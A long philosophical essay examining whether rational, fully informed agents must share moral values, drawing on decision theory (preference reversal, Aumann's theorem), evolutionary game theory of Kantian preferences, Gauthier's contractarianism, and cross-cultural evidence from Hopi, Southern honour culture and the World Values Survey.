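1. For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. So either B ≽* A or A ≽* B, and the second agent satisfies completeness.
2. If A ≽* B and B ≽* C, then B ≽ A and C ≽ B. By transitivity C ≽ A, which means that A ≽* C.
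3. If A ≽* B and B ≽* C, the first agent ranks B between C and A, and is indifferent between B and some gamble on them. The second agent is indifferent between the same options, so continuity holds.
4. For the first agent, B ≽ A exactly when pB + (1 − p)C ≽ pA + (1 − p)C. Reversing both comparisons gives A ≽* B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽* pB + (1 − p)C, which is independence.

The second agent's utilities are the first agent's multiplied by −1. Leila's opposite is also indifferent when the chance of supplying everyone is 60%. When it rises to 70%, he prefers to supply half the village, because the gamble is too likely to give everyone clean water. He can know everything Leila knows and assign the same probabilities.

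Reversing a consistent agent's preferences gives another consistent agent, and the two want different things unless they are indifferent between all options. So an argument that relies only on consistency and knowledge of non-moral facts can't prove that agents converge. Smith's old requirement that desires be unified doesn't help, since a general wish for people to suffer is as unified as a general wish for them to flourish. The requirement to treat like cases alike doesn't help either, because the reversed agent is indifferent between two options exactly when the original is. If Leila doesn't care which day of the week people drink clean water, neither does her opposite.

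### Agreement about facts

In 1976 Robert Aumann published a theorem about agents who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they receive any private information, and who update them correctly. If their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

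Suppose a ring is in one of four drawers in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob think each drawer equally likely. A friend tells Ann which half of the row it is in, and tells Bob only whether it is in drawer 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other received. The ring is in drawer 1. Ann and Bob want to know how likely it is to be in an end drawer.

Ann has learned that the ring is in drawer 1 or 2, so her answer is 1/2. Bob knows only that it is not in drawer 4, so his is 1/3. They announce their answers at the same time. Bob learns nothing from Ann's answer, because she would have said 1/2 whichever half the ring was in. But Ann learns from Bob's answer that drawer 4 is ruled out. If her hint had been drawers 3 and 4, she would now know that the ring was in drawer 3, and her answer would fall to 0. She says 1/2 again, so Bob infers that the ring is in drawer 1 or 2 and changes his answer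 to 1/2.

In the general proof, let S be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann's possible states of information divide S into parts, and since her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same in every part. Her prior probability for the event given S is an average of her probabilities in the parts, so it is the same number. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Because they share a prior, they have the same probability for the event given S, so their present probabilities are equal.

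The theorem does not depend on what Ann and Bob want. Ann may hope to return the ring to its owner while Bob hopes to steal it, but both will still arrive at 1/2. Caligula and a paediatrician could likewise agree on exactly how much pain an injury would cause a child.

A moral realist could try to apply the theorem to moral beliefs. If "cruelty is wrong" is true or false, agents can assign it a probability, and those with a common prior could not knowingly disagree about it. But people with different moral intuitions may start with different probabilities, and consistency does not require them to share a prior. Creatures of unrelated origin seem even less likely to share one. Even if they did, the theorem would not guarantee that the probability they agreed on was close to the truth. And unless internalism is true, they could agree that cruelty is wrong without all being motivated to avoid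 it.

### Requirements beyond consistency

Most defenders of convergence never thought that rationality was just consistency, so the reversal proof doesn't refute their view. But it shows that they need to add a requirement that an agent can meet while its opposite fails. Kantians try to supply one by requiring respect for other agents' humanity. Parfit's claim that the nature of agony gives us reasons to want to avoid it would also supply one, since the opposite of someone who avoids agony seeks it.

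John Broome has argued that consistency may depend on substantive rationality. The woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea could deny that her preferences are circular. She might say that tea when she could have had juice is a different outcome from tea when she could have had coffee. To call her inconsistent, we must say that the difference isn't worth caring about, which is already a judgement about what it makes sense to want. This makes Hume's position harder to hold, because someone who refuses every such judgement can hardly call any preferences inconsistent. But the judgement is only about which outcomes to treat as the same, so Leila's opposite can accept it as easily as Leila can.

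A defender of convergence would be taking a shortcut by declaring that nobody who values cruelty is rational, and Sobel credits Smith with avoiding it. Parfit explained the problem in discussing philosophers who think that any desire is rational if it survives ideal deliberation. These philosophers may hope that someone who thought clearly would not prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If they make this true by definition, they concede that some desires are irrational in themselves, but if they offer it as a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is correct.

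The complaint about definitions also applies to Caligula. Gibbard and Street stipulate that he is coherent, but nobody has described the rest of his mind, and a brief description can conceal an impossibility. We can picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, although Euclid proved that there isn't one. A Kantian can say that Caligula is impossible in the same way, and that we would find the contradiction if we knew how he justified everything he does. This is a fair reason not to rely much on the imagined case alone. The reversal proof avoids this doubt because it shows directly that the opposite preferences satisfy the axioms, but it cannot settle whether they would satisfy some richer standard of reason.

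Full knowledge might change what Caligula wants, even if logic doesn't. He is supposed to know everything relevant, which presumably includes what it is like to be a tortured child. A defender of convergence may say that knowing this fully requires imagining the pain from the inside, and that no one could do that without wanting it to stop.

This is the most promising reply, because it relies on a fact about understanding and not on a definition of "rational". But wanting an imagined pain of one's own to stop is different from wanting another person's pain to stop. A boxer who has been knocked out knows what it is like and still tries to knock out his opponent. A man who was badly burned may wish the same on his enemy because he knows how terrible it is. These examples show that vivid knowledge of pain can guide a desire to cause it, although the people in them may be angry or may not have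 thought about it for long, so a cruel desire might not survive complete understanding. If the defender answers that they haven't *really* understood, she needs a test of understanding other than whether they are still willing to hurt people.

The reply also covers fewer agents than the strong claim does. A creature that had never felt pain might be unable to imagine what pain feels like, however well it predicted the behavior of injured animals. If it can pass the knowledge threshold without this understanding, the strong claim applies to it but the reply does not. If it can never pass the threshold, the strong claim doesn't apply to it either.

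### From a possible agent to a common one

If rationality is just consistency and good information, exceptions to convergence are possible, though richer accounts of rationality may not count these exceptions as rational agents. If the strong claim is that convergence must happen, one possible exception is enough to refute it. If it is a prediction about the advanced agents that will actually exist, a merely possible Caligula doesn't refute it, and we need to know how many of those agents would resemble him.

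Street uses her coherent eccentrics, who also include a grass-counter and a hand-clasper, to argue against moral realism. She argues that if moral truths are independent of us, we are probably as hopeless at recognising them as the eccentrics are, much as someone holding one of many lottery tickets has probably not won. *Moral lottery* (2011) objects that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works. We have no comparable reason to think every system of values is equally likely to be true.

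The same objection applies to guesses about how common different values are. Every consistent benefactor has a reversed counterpart who is a consistent enemy of the same people, but it doesn't follow that half of all agents are enemies. Shelving library books from Z to A is as consistent as shelving them from A to Z, but hardly any library does it, because librarians copy one another and readers expect the usual order. Some reversed agents would be rare too. The opposite of someone who wants above all to stay alive wants above all to die, and would probably not survive long. Caligula, however, can value his own survival and health as much as anyone, since he needs both to go on torturing. How many agents like him there would be depends on how agents come to have their values and on which agents last.

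## Whether selection and bargaining lead agents to the same values

A perfectly consistent agent can still leave no descendants, or find nobody willing to deal with it. Some economists and philosophers have therefore looked for pressures other than pure reason that push agents towards moral conduct. If such a pressure worked in the same direction everywhere, creatures of unrelated origin could develop similar values even if none of them discovered a moral truth.

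### Selection for partly Kantian preferences

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences would last in a large population whose members meet in pairs and play a game. Each member does whatever best satisfies her own preferences, without knowing her partner's. The number of descendants she leaves depends only on her payoff from the game. She may have any preferences, but if acting on them gives her a lower payoff than others get, they will gradually disappear.

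The preferences that do best have the form

utility = (1 − k) × payoff(x, y) + k × payoff(x, x),

where x is her own action and y is her partner's. The first payoff is what she actually gets. The second is what she would get if her partner did the same as her, and k is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to the question "what if everyone did this?" An agent with k = 0 is purely selfish. An agent with k = 1 ignores what her partner is doing and chooses the action that would be best if both of them took it. Alger and Weibull present this as an application of Kant's categorical imperative. The link is loose, as the economist John Roemer concedes about his own similar theory, according to Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*.

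The value of k that survives depends on assortment, the tendency of similar agents to meet each other. Suppose nearly everyone does y, and a few newcomers with different preferences do x. Let s be the chance that a newcomer's partner is another newcomer. On average, newcomers earn (1 − s) × payoff(x, y) + s × payoff(x, x), which is the utility function above with s in place of k. If the established population has k = s, its members already choose the action that maximises this sum, so newcomers who act differently earn less. If the established population acts differently, newcomers can earn more and spread. Alger and Weibull prove both results under some technical conditions.

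If people meet at random, a rare newcomer hardly ever meets another one, so s is 0 and selfishness survives. For siblings, s is 1/2 if each child takes its values from one randomly chosen parent. A child with a rare new value almost always has just one parent who holds it, and a sibling takes its values from that parent half the time. Teaching can have a similar effect. Suppose a new ethics course changes the values of 40 students in a class of 100, and each graduate has an even chance of going into business with a classmate. The chance that a changed student's partner has also changed is 1/2 × 39/99, or about 0.2.

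### A prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while someone who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A selfish player defects whatever her partner does. A player who gives weight k to the moral question has these utilities:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
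|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 3k |
| She defects | 5 − 4k | 1 |

For example, defecting against a cooperator is worth (1 − k) × 5 + k × 1, or 5 − 4k. She cooperates with a cooperator once k reaches 1/2 and with a defector once k reaches 1/3.

She needs a higher k to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector because she has more to gain by defecting against a cooperator. Defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The moral consideration is equally strong in both cases, because mutual cooperation is always better than mutual defection by 2. If k were 0.4, she would cooperate with defectors and betray cooperators, which doesn't fit what most people mean by morality.

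Alger and Weibull analyse the same game with 2 added to every payoff, which doesn't affect anyone's choices, and let players randomise. When both players have the same k, they never cooperate if k is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. Between those values, each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k). Selection favours k = 1/2 for full siblings, who would each cooperate two times in three, and k = 1/4 for half-siblings, who would never cooperate.

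These players are equally rational and have correct beliefs about whom they are likely to meet, but their values differ because of whom their ancestors tended to meet. Selection would favour a k of about 1/2 in an intelligent species whose young grow up beside their siblings and deal mainly with them for life. It would favour a k of 0 in an intelligent species on another planet where ocean currents scatter the larvae and adults deal only with strangers. Nothing in the model suggests that learning more would change either species' values.

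A person's k can also depend on whom she is dealing with. The model predicts that she will be quite moral with her family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. If people can recognise members of their own group, and new values arise in one group at a time, it predicts some morality within the group and none towards outsiders. The business graduates would then have a k of about 0.4 with classmates and 0 with everyone else.

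A high k is also not the same as kindness. Ariel Rubinstein suggested an example to Alger and Weibull that can be pictured as two drivers meeting at a one-lane bridge. If one drives on and the other waits, the first gains 2 and the second gains 1. If both do the same thing, neither gains anything. In a country where everybody drives on, a selfish visitor waits, because 1 is better than 0. An altruist waits too. A Kantian visitor (k = 1) tosses a coin, because that is the best policy if both drivers follow it. The locals gain 2 from meeting the selfish visitor, but only 1 on average from meeting the Kantian.

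Agents with k = 1 may not even coordinate their actions. Istrate points out that several actions can be equally good if everyone takes them, and that agents who cannot communicate may choose different ones. If four players each pick at random among three such actions, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 27.

### Groups and visible values

Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, extend the model to a population living in many groups of two. Some offspring stay in the group where they were born and others migrate, and all compete for the places of adults who die. Because some stay, neighbours are often related. Relatedness here is the chance that two neighbours inherited the same trait from the same ancestor.

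If neighbours cannot see each other's values, k evolves towards relatedness. The earlier model showed that a population with the right k would resist newcomers. Alger and Lehmann add that gradual changes would also lead a population to that k, provided that, among other conditions, k has little effect on relatedness. They cite laboratory experiments in which people seem to act on a mixture of Kantian motives and concern for others, but say it is an open question whether such results vindicate the theory.

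If neighbours can see each other's values, k also depends on how they respond. Suppose that someone who sees that her neighbour is generous works harder as a result. Generosity then pays better, and selection favours a k above relatedness. If she takes advantage of her neighbour and works less, selection favours a k below it. Let r be relatedness and let ρ be how much a neighbour's action changes for each unit of change in one's own. An evolved k between 0 and 1 then satisfies

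k = (r + ρ) / (1 + rρ).

When relatedness is 0.25, k is about 0.43 if the response is 0.2 and about 0.05 if the response is −0.2. A k of 1 is never stable under these conditions.

The result changes again if individuals can have different values towards different types of partner. A population can then resist all newcomers if its members have k = 1 towards their own type and a k towards other types that depends only on how those types respond. This combines complete morality among similar agents with a purely strategic attitude to everyone else. Alger and Lehmann could not establish whether gradual evolution would produce such a population, but this would be the relevant case if advanced agents could read each other's values and adjust their own accordingly.

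Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, consider small groups connected by limited migration and sometimes by conflict. They find that group size, the migration rate, the risk of conflict and cultural loyalty also affect the strength of people's different motives. Agents of unrelated origin would have to have had much the same history before selection gave them the same k.

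### Morality as a bargain

Selection changes preferences over generations, but Gauthier argues in *Morals by agreement* (1986) that self-interested agents can rationally accept moral constraints with the preferences they already have. He begins with the economists' view that a rational agent maximises her own utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who do this directly both defect and get a payoff of 1 each. If they agreed to cooperate and kept the agreement, they would get 3 each, but either would get still more by breaking it while the other kept it. Hobbes attributes this reasoning to a "Fool", who asks why he should keep a promise when he would gain by breaking it.

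Gauthier answers that people should choose rationally among dispositions as well as among acts. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most each time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If others can tell the two apart, they will cooperate only with the constrained maximiser, and she will end up better off. Koons (1994) explains that people need only be "translucent" for this, meaning each has a reasonably good chance of recognising the other's disposition.

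How good a chance they need depends on the payoffs and on how many constrained maximisers there are. Let c be their share of the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for her own kind and cooperates with him. With the payoffs used above, the average results are

constrained: c(3p + 1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − q)

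straightforward: c(5q + 1 − q) + (1 − c).

The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than 3/2 + 1/(2c), where c is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. If half the population is like her, p must be more than 2.5 times q. If only one person in ten is like her, p must be more than 6.5 times q. An honest person therefore needs to be a very good judge of character when most other people are dishonest.

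The argument also depends on deception being difficult, because otherwise an agent would do best by appearing to be a constrained maximiser and defecting unnoticed. More intelligent agents might be better at detecting deception, but they might also be better at deceiving, and it is unclear which ability would grow faster.

Self-interested agents must also agree on terms. According to Koons, Gauthier defines a just distribution as one that makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible. A person's relative benefit is her gain from cooperating as a fraction of the most she could have gained. Suppose two farmers would harvest 40 and 10 sacks of grain alone, but 150 together if they dug a canal. If each sack is worth the same to both, they should split the extra 100 sacks equally, ending up with 90 and 60. Farmers who started with different harvests would end up with different shares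 under the same principle.

Hardly anyone has ever made such an agreement, and Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that treats the contract as a thought experiment, meant to show what practical rationality requires of someone living among other rational people when agreement is possible and benefits them. This answers Dworkin's objection, but the requirement then applies only in those circumstances.

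### When one party does not need the others

Koons notes that Gauthier's argument also requires everyone to be worse off if all are unjust than if all are just. This may not be true of a sufficiently strong party. *Glaucon's Problem*, a review of Gauthier's book, begins with Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic* who claims that justice is only the advantage of the stronger and that the strong exploit the weak whenever they can.

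Suppose a kingdom with warships trades with an island that has none, and the trade is worth 3 to each. If the kingdom seized the harbour, it would get 4 and the islanders would get nothing, so it has no selfish reason to prefer fair trade. The islanders could offer it 4.5 of the total 6 not to seize the harbour, but that would be tribute. Gauthier excludes coercion from the starting point of a fair bargain, but a self-interested kingdom has no reason to accept a starting point that gives up its main advantage.

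Hume imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. Gauthier similarly accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

Among human beings, the self-interest of the strong gives the weak some protection, because the strong sleep and grow old and the weak can combine. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. Self-interest gives the least protection when a civilisation meets another that is thousands of years behind it, and the Kantian prediction is supposed to cover such encounters.

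### Similar conduct and different aims

These models give some reason to expect agents in similar conditions to behave similarly. Creatures that deal mainly with relatives, or that can judge each other's honesty and have much to gain from trade, would probably cooperate a good deal wherever they evolved. This supports a weak claim of convergence in conduct, and may help explain why some rules of cooperation recur across human societies.

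Selection in these models does not support a claim about final values, because it acts only on what agents do. Alger and Weibull's stability result does not cover newcomers who would act exactly like the established population, since they would earn just as much. For example, someone who keeps promises out of love for their neighbours may leave as many descendants as someone who keeps them out of fear of a god.

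Even agents with the same k want different things, because each cares about her own payoff. Alger and Weibull apply their formula to a contest in which two rivals can each attack or hold back. The prize is worth v, and losing a fight costs c, which is more than v. Each rival attacks with probability

(1 − k)/(1 + k) × v/c.

If v is 6 and c is 10, selfish rivals each attack 60% of the time. Siblings with k = 1/2 each attack 20% of the time, so both attack in 4% of contests, even though their preferences have the same form.

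Bargaining doesn't change people's aims. The two sisters might agree to sell enough of their valley for a small reservoir and fence off the rest for the orchid, and both might keep the agreement while still disagreeing about whether the orchid matters. If the sister who doesn't care about it could one day sell the rest of the valley without needing anything from the other, her reasons for bargaining would no longer count in favor of sparing the orchid.

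## What human societies show about shared and differing values

If relatives everywhere gain by helping one another, and traders everywhere gain by keeping their word, people in unconnected societies should approve of some of the same conduct, and anthropologists can check whether they do. If the strong claim is true, any remaining differences must come from ignorance or bad reasoning, so testing it requires finding out why societies disagree as well as how much.

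### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) proposed that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. Using the theory of games in which all players can gain, they predicted that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They looked for signs of this approval in the ethnographic records of 60 societies.

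Whitehouse later wrote that all seven appear to be judged good everywhere. *Universals of Morality (without God)* (Godfrey, 2024) quotes his discussion of the one apparent exception, a society that seemed to approve of a certain kind of stealing. Whitehouse argues that this stealing was a courageous assertion of dominance, so people were putting bravery ahead of respect for property.

He may be right, but if so, two societies can approve of all seven kinds of behaviour and still disagree about whether to punish a thief or admire him. Knowing that people consider something good does not tell us how much weight they give it when it conflicts with something else. The explanation also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher could explain away almost any exception to one principle by citing another.

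Some of the principles also favour particular people. In a supplement to their study, Curry and colleagues list earlier findings of agreement across cultures, including a survey that found moderate or high loyalty to the local community in 77 of 83 societies (93%), but to the wider society in only 60 of 84 (71%). Two villages that both prize loyalty to one's own village share a principle that could lead them to fight each other. These loyalty figures don't support the conclusion of a popular summary from ProSocial World (2018) that everyone agrees it is right to promote the common good.

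In other findings from the supplement, samples of people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how far to tolerate various antisocial acts and how severely to punish them. Together with the findings from the 60 societies, this is good evidence for a weak convergence claim about humans. It doesn't show that better reasoning produced the agreement, since the models of selection and bargaining predict much of it among creatures that never reason about morality.

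### Mackie's argument from disagreement

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie used the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and classes within a society to argue that there are no objective moral facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he did not think that disagreement alone proved this, because scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they have to speculate from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. He found this more plausible than the idea that societies perceive objective values, but mostly very badly.

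Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts, since people might approve of monogamy out of habit and happen to be right. The argument from disagreement to the conclusion that there are no moral facts needs another premise, such as David Wiggins's principle that a truth will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". If that principle is correct, moral realism predicts that people in favourable circumstances will mostly agree, and widespread disagreement among them would count against realism.

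Some realists, including McGrath, reject the premise that moral facts require convergence. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes "divergentist" realists, who say that scientific disagreement is more common and lasting than their opponents admit, and that it gives nobody a reason to doubt that there are physical facts. A realist can also claim only that people can discover some moral truths in good conditions, and accept that other moral questions are too hard for us or have no definite answer. These positions may defend realism against Mackie, but realists who hold them can't also use realism to support the strong claim, because they expect some well-informed people to go on disagreeing.

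Realists who do expect convergence have to explain why there is so little of it now. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call their answers defusing explanations. A defusing explanation traces a moral disagreement to something other than differing values. The usual ones are:

- factual error: people disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects;
- bias: rich and poor people disagree about taxes because each group wants to keep more money;
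- different circumstances: two societies both permit killing only in extreme situations, but one of them often faces famine and therefore permits infanticide;
- shared principles applied differently: people hold the same general values but disagree about what those values require in a particular case.

The strong claim depends on explanations like these because it concerns agents above the knowledge threshold, and no human society is above it. Every society has false beliefs, vested interests and members who reason badly. A difference between two societies therefore counts against the strong claim only if it would remain after people had corrected all these faults. Fitzpatrick notes that it is difficult to decide how demanding such conditions should be. If no human could meet them, we can learn little from observation about what would happen under them, but if they are easy to meet, people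 who meet them can obviously still disagree.

### Birds on strings

Richard Brandt was one of the first philosophers to look for a moral disagreement that could not be explained away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Psychology* (Doris et al.), he found most ethnographies unhelpful because they rarely recorded enough of the factual beliefs behind the attitudes they described. He therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi people of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954.

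Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom survived long. One informant told Brandt, "Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected many white Americans to object, and he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference, such as that animals feel no pain or that they are rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. The Hopi held neither belief. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

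Michele Moody-Adams objected in 1997 that words and actions get their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider cannot be sure that people in two cultures are judging the same thing. The encyclopedia replies that if this problem couldn't be overcome, it would be just as serious for those who claim to find agreement. A researcher who didn't know what the game with the birds meant to the Hopi wouldn't know what "bravery" meant in 60 other societies either. According to the encyclopedia, careful observation and interviews can overcome the difficulty in many cases, which seems reasonable.

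Brandt's evidence also doesn't show whether the disagreement would have survived long reflection by both sides. He ruled out the factual beliefs he could think of as causes, so an obvious factual error probably wasn't responsible. But someone can know that birds feel pain without having thought hard about it. A Hopi parent who had to defend the game to a critic might have changed her mind, or she might have persuaded the critic that he was sentimental about birds.

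### Honour and violence in the American South

Doris and Plakias rely on a 1996 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen that many white people in the American South belong to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary. Nisbett and Cohen trace this culture to herding. Cattle, unlike fields, can be stolen overnight, so herders who live far from any police benefit from a reputation for fierce retaliation. Many white settlers in the South came from herding regions of Britain and settled in places suitable for herding.

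*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) says the idea that honour norms exist to deter attackers is speculative, but Nisbett and Cohen's evidence about present attitudes does not depend on it. They found that white southern men were much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that arose from arguments, but no more likely to be involved in those during robberies or other felonies. In surveys, white southerners more often said that violence would be "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man".

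Nisbett and Cohen also sent letters to hundreds of employers across the United States, supposedly from a hardworking 27-year-old looking for a job. In one version, he admitted that he had been convicted of manslaughter for killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he admitted stealing a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies the researchers assessed, those from southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than those from northern employers. Replies to the car thief did not differ between the two regions.

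In a laboratory experiment with white male students from both regions at the University of Michigan, an accomplice bumped into some of the students in a narrow corridor and swore at them. Saliva tests showed that cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by about 85% in insulted southerners and about 35% in insulted northerners, compared with about 40% in students from either region who were not insulted. Testosterone rose by about 14% in insulted southerners and 5% in insulted northerners, compared with about 4% in both groups without an insult.

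These measures are not equally relevant to values. The hormones show that the southerners were more upset, but a man can be furious and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The letters are also ambiguous. One southern employer told the applicant that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in", and called the killing an unfortunate incident. This sounds more like forgiveness than approval. Fitzpatrick reports that Brian Leiter, and Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questioned whether northerners and southerners disagree about when violence is permissible, or differ only in how readily they forgive it and how strongly they condemn it.

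The surveys are the best evidence of a moral disagreement, because they asked whether violence was justified. Fraser and Hauser could say that northerners disapprove of violence more strongly than southerners but agree with them about when it is justified. Even so, a difference in degree can matter for the strong claim. Two jurors may agree that a killing was wrong and that the victim provoked it, yet want very different sentences because one takes the provocation more seriously.

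### Whether the honour case can be defused

Doris and Plakias considered whether bias, factual error or irrationality could explain the difference. Biased people typically make exceptions for themselves or their friends, but the southern employers sympathised with a stranger from Michigan, so people can apply a violent code impartially. It is also hard to see how southerners would benefit from being "quick on the draw", as Doris and Plakias put it.

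Factual error doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Northerners and southerners agree that the man in the bar humiliated the applicant, and both can recognize an insult. One could object that "insult" is partly evaluative, so people who seem to agree about the facts may not. The encyclopedia replies that this objection doesn't help anyone who blames the disagreement on factual error, because that explanation requires separating facts from values. It grants that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how many deaths their code leads to. But they might also accept the deaths for the sake of honour, and the encyclopedia argues that anyone who predicts otherwise has to supply the evidence.

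To blame irrationality for the disputed attitudes, one would need evidence of a mental fault that is independent of those attitudes, and evidence that the fault causes them. The encyclopedia identifies no such evidence. It rightly requires independent evidence, since otherwise the charge of irrationality would be true by definition.

Different circumstances may explain how the code began, but not why it continues, since southerners now have police and hardly any of them herd animals for a living. The disagreement may instead rest on a factual mistake, which is harder to rule out. Some southerners may approve of retaliation because they believe it still protects their families, and if it no longer does, they could correct that belief. Others may regard honour as a final value, and learning about the history of cattle theft would give them no reason to abandon it. The surveys do not distinguish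 these groups. It would help to ask people whether a man should answer an insult that nobody else will ever hear about, if ignoring it would not endanger his family.

Fitzpatrick grants most of what Doris and Plakias say but still defends convergence, using a theory of how people acquire norms that Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006. On this theory, children unconsciously absorb the norms of the people around them. When they later see someone break a norm, they immediately feel anger or disgust and judge the action wrong, without being aware of the norm. This would explain why many people condemn consensual incest between siblings but cannot say what is wrong with it. People can also examine their judgements slowly and consciously, but they seldom do, since it takes effort and their neighbours may punish dissent.

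Many realists think people discover moral truths through reflective equilibrium, the method Singer and Scanlon used, which involves adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. If Sripada and Stich are right, most people who answered Nisbett and Cohen's questions were reporting judgements they had absorbed and never examined. Fitzpatrick concludes that these respondents' disagreement has not been tested by reflective equilibrium, because they have not used it.

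This is a strong reply to the claim that the honour case refutes convergence, but it is no evidence that northerners and southerners would agree if they used the method. Each might become perfectly coherent and still disagree, as Ines and Tomas did at their clinic. Fitzpatrick's point also applies to evidence of agreement. If people absorbed their approval of bravery and loyalty without reflection, the 60 societies don't show what people would value after reflecting. Leiter therefore thinks that disputes among philosophers, who at least try to reflect, are a better test.

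### The same values with different weights

Doris and Plakias also cite an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, which Fitzpatrick describes. The researchers gave Chinese students and American students of European descent a story about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

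The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would have caused suffering. Neither group had anything to gain, since the murder was imaginary. But the students might have disagreed about other facts, such as how often officials who frame one innocent man go on to frame others.

Fitzpatrick thinks the study also shows considerable agreement. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople, which suggests they thought someone had wronged the innocent man. Both groups seem to value individual liberty and a peaceful community, but to differ about which matters more in this case. He suggests that such disagreements trouble realists less than disagreements about the values themselves. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) disputes a defence of this kind by C. D. Meyers (2013), who claimed that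 people in such disputes agree about moral values.

This kind of agreement is not enough to support the strong claim. Ines and Tomas also held the same values, but they ranked them differently and so chose different patients.

Researchers have found other differences that affect many kinds of moral judgement. In 2010 Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, do not judge causing harm by acting to be worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Urban Mayan people nearby and Western internet users judge the action to be substantially worse. The encyclopedia describes this as a compelling example of moral difference, and Fraser and Hauser, who had doubted the honour case, agree.

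The urban and rural Maya share a heritage, so the result fits Mackie's view that moral codes follow ways of life. Alternatively, city dwellers may have learned to notice a real moral distinction because they have had more schooling. But utilitarians, who have thought about the question at length, side with the villagers and say that only the consequences matter. It is therefore hard to call either group mistaken without first settling a dispute in moral philosophy.

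In a 2016 study, Clark Barrett and colleagues compared how much people's moral judgements depended on whether an act was intentional in eight traditional small-scale societies and two Western ones. Intentions mattered a great deal in both Western societies and some of the others, but had little or no effect in the rest. Different circumstances might explain part of this variation. For example, people may pay less attention to intentions where it is easy to lie about them. If so, they might give intentions more weight when they could be sure what someone had meant to do.

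### Four decades of survey answers

Finding out whether societies are becoming more alike requires data from more than one point in time. The World Values Survey has asked national samples of adults about their values since 1981. Between then and 2022, more than 400,000 people in 76 countries took part in rounds that allow comparison over time, and 40 of the questions about values appeared in all seven rounds. Researchers can average each country's answers to each question and measure how widely the averages vary between countries.

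For 27 of the 40 questions, the spread grew. It increased by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The countries that moved furthest from the rest were mostly rich Western ones. These examples compare each country's first and last surveys, except that the figures for Canada and Hong Kong run from about 2000 to 2020:

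| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 = never, 1 = always) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (same scale) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong over those twenty years, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, but the gap between their views on homosexuality grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Wealth and contact with other countries are evidently not enough to make values converge worldwide. But neighbouring countries became more alike over the four decades, and the global divergence slowed. Among 33 countries with data for each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant change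 between the 2000s and the 2010s. Different questions might also give a different result.

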